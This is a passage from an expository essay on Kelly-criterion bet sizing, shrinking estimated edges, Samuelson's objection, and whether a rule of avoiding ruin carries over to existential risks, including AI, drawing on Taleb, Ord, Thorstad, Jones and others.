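c = s²/(s² + τ²)

A statistician would shrink a measured edge before using it, multiplying it by the share of the variation in measured edges that reflects real differences rather than noise. When noise and real differences are equally large, half Kelly on the raw record is the same bet as full Kelly on the shrunk estimate. If the noise is larger, full Kelly on the raw record has negative expected growth. Li points out that a bettor who shrinks the estimate and also cuts the fraction for the same reason corrects twice, which is cautious but reduces growth.

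In the online poker data of Potter van Loon and colleagues, the slope between one half-year's win rate and the next is 0.167, which corresponds to Li's fraction. Players with records like those, often just a few thousand hands, should have staked around one sixth of what their raw win rates suggested. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) also recommends cutting the stake in case the edge is an overestimate, but only to between half and full Kelly, which is far too much to stake on the basis of a short poker record.

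In poker, the estimate should shrink towards a negative number because rake makes the average player a loser. For the player who has won 5 bb/100 over 100,000 hands, the standard error is about 2.8. If true win rates among comparable players average −3 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 4, the best estimate of this player's win rate is about 2.3 bb/100, and the Kelly bankroll rises from 16 buy-ins to 35. The weak point of the method is that the figures for comparable players are guesses, and the player has to estimate s too. Lillo and colleagues still call estimation risk an open problem. Even so, full Kelly with a realistic win rate gives 35 buy-ins, which is close to the 30 that Little recommends for cash games.

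Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994 with $50,000, using Kelly stakes and deliberately low estimates of the edge. Over 101 days of betting, the system made $123,000, against an expected $89,000, and needed at most about $10,000 of the bankroll to cover bets. Thorp thought luck explained only part of the surplus because his estimates were low, but one season's results are not enough to confirm this.

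Without an edge, the Kelly bet is zero. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models in April 2026 on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season, with instructions to make a betting bankroll grow as fast as possible. Each model played the season five times, writing its own prediction software and betting at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5%. Average losses ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs went broke. In 7 runs the model wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. One of Kimi K2.5's runs ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Bad staking made the losses worse, but the main cause was that the models' predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked this out and cut its stakes to pennies, the closest the rules allowed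 to betting nothing. A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5% from 39 bets, which could easily be luck. The results may not apply to models released after spring 2026.

### Samuelson's objection

The case for Kelly betting assumes that the bettor's goal is growth. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years that this is one preference among many, including in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years to Act Are Long* (1979). He accepted that, given enough time, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of someone using a different fraction. But people can reasonably care about how far behind the Kelly bettor finishes in the remaining cases.

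Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything on each toss of the 53% coin. Staking everything gives an expected capital after ten tosses of 1.79 times the starting amount, compared with 1.04 times for Kelly betting.

A very cautious person might instead want to keep the expected value of 1/capital as low as possible. For this person, losing half the money is as bad as any gain, however large, would be good. At full Kelly a win multiplies capital by 2p and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 − p), so each toss multiplies the expected value of 1/capital by

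p/(2p) + (1 − p)/(2(1 − p)) = 1

Even over a million tosses, full Kelly is worth exactly as much to this person as not betting at all. The best stake for them is about half Kelly. Hakobyan and Lototsky describe Robert Merton's more general result that, in a continuous-time model, the best stake for each member of a standard family of preferences is its own fixed multiple of the Kelly bet.

Kelly's defenders reply that their case doesn't depend on how anyone values money. Thorp cites proofs that the Kelly bettor's capital eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of what any essentially different strategy produces, and that Kelly reaches distant targets in the shortest average time. These theorems are correct, but they don't show why someone should prefer a strategy with those properties, which was Samuelson's question. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling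 Laws* (2026), a paper on computing Kelly bets, concedes in a footnote that Kelly is not optimal for every investor, even in the long run.

Full Kelly's advantage over half Kelly can also take longer than a career to appear reliably. Thorp compares the two on the same tosses of a 51% coin. After 10,000 tosses, full Kelly is ahead by only half a standard deviation, so it leads 69% of the time. For the 5 bb/100 poker player, full Kelly needs about 520,000 hands to have an 84% chance of being ahead, or 21 years at a live player's 25,000 hands a year. Thorp replies that choosing a game with a 1.1% edge over one with a 1.0% edge takes two million bets to pay off with the same reliability, and nobody calls that choice unimportant. That's fair, but choosing the better game has no downside, while full Kelly carries a one-in-two chance of losing half the bankroll.

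Samuelson was right that mathematics can't determine what a bettor's goal should be. It does show that staking more than Kelly leads to slower long-run growth and deeper losses in return for a small chance of a very large fortune. A few people want that trade-off. Thorp gives the extreme example of a gambler who must multiply the starting capital by 1,024 in ten tosses. Only staking everything on every toss has any chance of working. Matt Berkey's argument for taking a huge risk with $20,000 is similar, since he wanted a chance to reach the next level more than he wanted steady growth.

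## Does "avoid ruin first" apply to irreversible risks to civilization?

Matt Berkey went broke five or six times and kept playing, because a poker player can usually find more money, but humanity could not come back from extinction. Some writers conclude that "avoid ruin first" becomes an absolute rule at this scale, and that no benefit justifies any risk of ruin.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the best-known version of the argument:

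1. Global ruin, such as the extinction of humanity, is an absorbing barrier. Nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.
2. People who accept one small risk of ruin have the same reason to accept the next one, so small risks repeat.
3. With enough repetition, even a risk of one in ten thousand makes ruin certain.
4. The harm lasts forever, so its cost is effectively infinite, while the possible gains are finite.
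5. Nobody should therefore weigh such a risk against its benefits. The only acceptable choice is not to take it.

The argument covers only harm that can spread across the whole world. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because a reactor accident stays local, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants. A reader can reject their view of crops and still accept the general argument.

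### Repeated risks

The hazard is the probability of ruin in one period, given survival until then. If it stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is 63% over 10,000 exposures and 99% over 46,000. Taleb and colleagues are right that a constant hazard leads to certain ruin. But hazards can change. The chance of surviving forever is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

where h₁ is the hazard in the first period, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. As long as no single hazard is 100%, this product stays above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total. A hazard that starts at 1% and halves each period adds up to 2%, which leaves about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

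A winning poker player at fixed stakes survives the same way. The player keeps taking risks, but each new hand is less dangerous than the last because the bankroll is growing.

The hazard does have to fall fast enough. If it is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the hazards add up to infinity and ruin is eventually certain. But ruin may still come very late, since the chance of surviving the first million periods is 87%.

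In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020) quotes him at length. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord recommends treating risk as a fixed budget to share among all future generations. Aird points out that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were tiny, since a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

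Ord thinks a continuing decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. A good institution or a better understanding of the dangers reduces risk in many centuries at once, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that the hazard will fall far enough. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser and more united short on detail. If a government with 5% of the world's people started to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many lives to protect, but the hazard would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who get richer value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend enough on safety to push the hazard towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties the hazard to consumption, when the most feared dangers come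 from new technology. Countries also tend to underspend on safety that mostly benefits others. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

The hazard may still fall, but these objections show that nobody has given a good reason to count on it. Poker players have such a reason, since their winnings go straight into the bankroll. For a civilization, growth could instead raise the hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes a scenario in which the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and each tenfold increase in consumption adds 0.023 percentage points. By the paper's formula, humanity then lasts about 890 years on average if consumption grows by 2% a year, and about 230 years if it grows by 30%.

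If the hazard will never fall, avoiding any one risk achieves less and justifies smaller sacrifices. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction, so the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk adds just one more, because every later century still carries a 20% risk. He compares two people who face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving. The second has practically no chance whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

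### When refusing a risk increases the total

Suppose a step carries a one-off 1% risk of ruin but cuts a background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. Taking it lowers the total risk over a century from 9.5% to 5.8%, though it takes about 20 years to make up for the risk it adds. A rule against ever taking a new risk of ruin would still forbid the step.

Taleb and colleagues anticipate this kind of case. They warn that an action meant to reduce a threat is "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences", and would rather stop whatever is causing the danger or put up barriers that keep the harm local. Their warning is a good reason to distrust the 1% figure. If the step's true risk is above 4.9%, refusing is safer over the century, so someone who underestimated the risk fivefold would be wrong to take the step. But checking whether the hidden risk is that large already involves comparing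 risks rather than refusing to compare them.

Some threats also have no human cause to remove. Thorstad discusses asteroids, and full protection against them would require the ability to deflect large ones. Ord thinks researching deflection is a bad idea, because people could use the same technology to send an asteroid towards Earth. Taleb and colleagues would presumably agree, but Ord reaches that conclusion by comparing the sizes of the two risks.

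A poker player can obey the rule "never risk ruin" by not playing, but every option open to humanity carries some risk, so the rule would forbid them all and give no guidance. "Minimize the total risk of ruin" is a less strict rule that humanity can follow by choosing the option with the lowest total risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a third rule: maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. His definition of existential catastrophe, which Thorstad quotes, covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship that made extinction almost impossible would therefore fail Bostrom's test, though it would score well if "ruin" meant only extinction. If "ruin" covers both kinds of catastrophe, his rule is the same as minimizing the total risk of ruin. Taken literally,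 either rule would require giving up any amount of ordinary well-being for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Bostrom avoids this by offering his only as a rule of thumb.

### Is the cost infinite?

Taleb and colleagues rule out weighing costs and benefits because the harm from ruin, added up over all future time, is infinite. But if that harm is infinite, a one-in-a-billion risk and a one-in-two risk both have infinite expected harm. We then can't use the calculation to rank them, or to explain why a total risk of 5.8% is better than one of 9.5%.

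A permanent improvement in people's lives, added up over the same endless future, is also infinite, although Taleb and colleagues call gains "necessarily finite". Under some of Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, the future has infinite value with faster growth and finite value without it. Their hypothetical planner then accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty. When both futures have infinite value, Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison "not defined".

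A small background risk that nobody can remove avoids these problems. At a constant one in a million per year, humanity lasts a million years on average. If each year has a limited value, losing a million years would be an enormous but finite loss that people can weigh against other things.

Someone can also refuse all risks of total loss without assuming that the harm lasts forever. Logarithmic utility, which Kelly bettors in effect maximize, assigns minus infinity to having nothing, so no prize makes up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. If utility is instead the square root of wealth, having nothing scores zero. A gambler with that utility would accept a 1% chance of losing everything for a 99% chance of gaining just over 2%, or a 50% chance of losing everything for an equal chance of slightly more than quadrupling the money. So whether any prize can justify a risk of ruin depends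 on the utility function.

### Double or nothing with the world

At the other extreme is someone who cares only about expected value. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. In the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried had just agreed, "very strongly", that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He accepted the hypothetical after asking to assume that the two Earths wouldn't affect each other. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never plainly said that he would keep playing,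 but he gave no sign that he would stop.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds it is 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that anything survives is 0.12%. All of that expected value comes from the one case in 840 that ends with 1,024 Earths. Thorp's gambler who stakes everything on every toss is in the same position, except that he stays alive after losing all his money.

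Here the hazard is constant, so repetition does make ruin certain. A risk-neutral player also has no good place to stop, because adding one more round to the plan always raises the expected value, but playing forever is sure to end with nothing.

Risk neutrality is easier to defend for lives than for money. A second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, but a utilitarian can reasonably say that people on a second Earth matter as much as people on this one. Like Samuelson's objection to Kelly, this preference can't be refuted mathematically, but we can calculate its consequences, and most people would treat them as a reason to reject it. Someone who valued the number of Earths by its square root would refuse even the first round, because the expected value of playing is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for keeping the Earth we have.

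### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a more realistic trade-off, calculating how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth from AI. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic and can grow without limit. If it is above 1, utility is bounded, so even infinite consumption is worth only a finite amount.

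In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and it is best to stop using AI when it reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the stopping ratio is 5, which Americans have already passed, so it is best not to start.

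A gambler with logarithmic utility refuses any chance of ruin, yet in Jones's model the same utility function justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. The results differ because a broke gambler has zero wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, while Jones gives death a utility of zero, which is worse than life today by a finite amount.

A second version has a one-time risk at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

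| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is much higher because people who already consume plenty still value extra years of life. In this scenario AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people who expect to gain that much life accept a larger chance of losing it all.

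Growiec and Prettner, in a paper they revised in April 2026, make a similar comparison with growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate. Their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table and formula give 0.28%.)

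At a risk aversion above 1, these limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because they assume a much higher value for a year of life today. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that it is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, while Jones uses six times. People in their model already have more than 99% of the utility they could ever have, so growth offers them almost nothing. Jones's value is more believable because it comes from the values that people and governments place on reducing the risk of death.

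Discounting matters as much as risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept 30% growth followed by certain extinction, provided the extinction came at least 196 years later. With logarithmic utility, 42 years is enough. A 3% discount rate makes a year of life two centuries from now worth about 0.3% of one today, which is hard to defend because the people living then will be just as alive as we are.

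The case for caution can be strong even if the possible loss is finite and future generations are ignored. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and that people care only about their own lives. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The ranges for these assumptions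 are guesses, so the shares depend on Jones's choices as much as on facts about the world.

### What a gambler has and a civilization lacks

Bankroll rules work for poker players partly because of advantages that a civilization doesn't have.

- A gambler can move to smaller stakes, as Ferguson did. A technology whose effects spread worldwide has no smaller game to drop to. The barriers that Taleb and colleagues recommend are an attempt to create one.
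- A broke gambler can borrow a new bankroll, but nobody can lend an extinct species a new start.
- Other players survive. When a professional goes broke, the rest can learn from the mistake, but nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner add that a species can replace individuals who die, so people may sensibly accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity as a whole. Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model leaves this out, and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.
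- A gambler can eventually measure an edge. A civilization that still exists has no ruin in its record, however dangerous its past was.

Even if we ignore that last problem, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Eighty years without a particular catastrophe are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual risk as high as 3.7%. Taleb and colleagues compare people who take comfort from such a record to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and calls the game safe.

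Estimates of the risk therefore depend heavily on judgment. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. At a 2008 Oxford conference, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A twofold difference like this can change the answer, as it does in Jones's simplest model when the risk rises from 1% to 2% a year.
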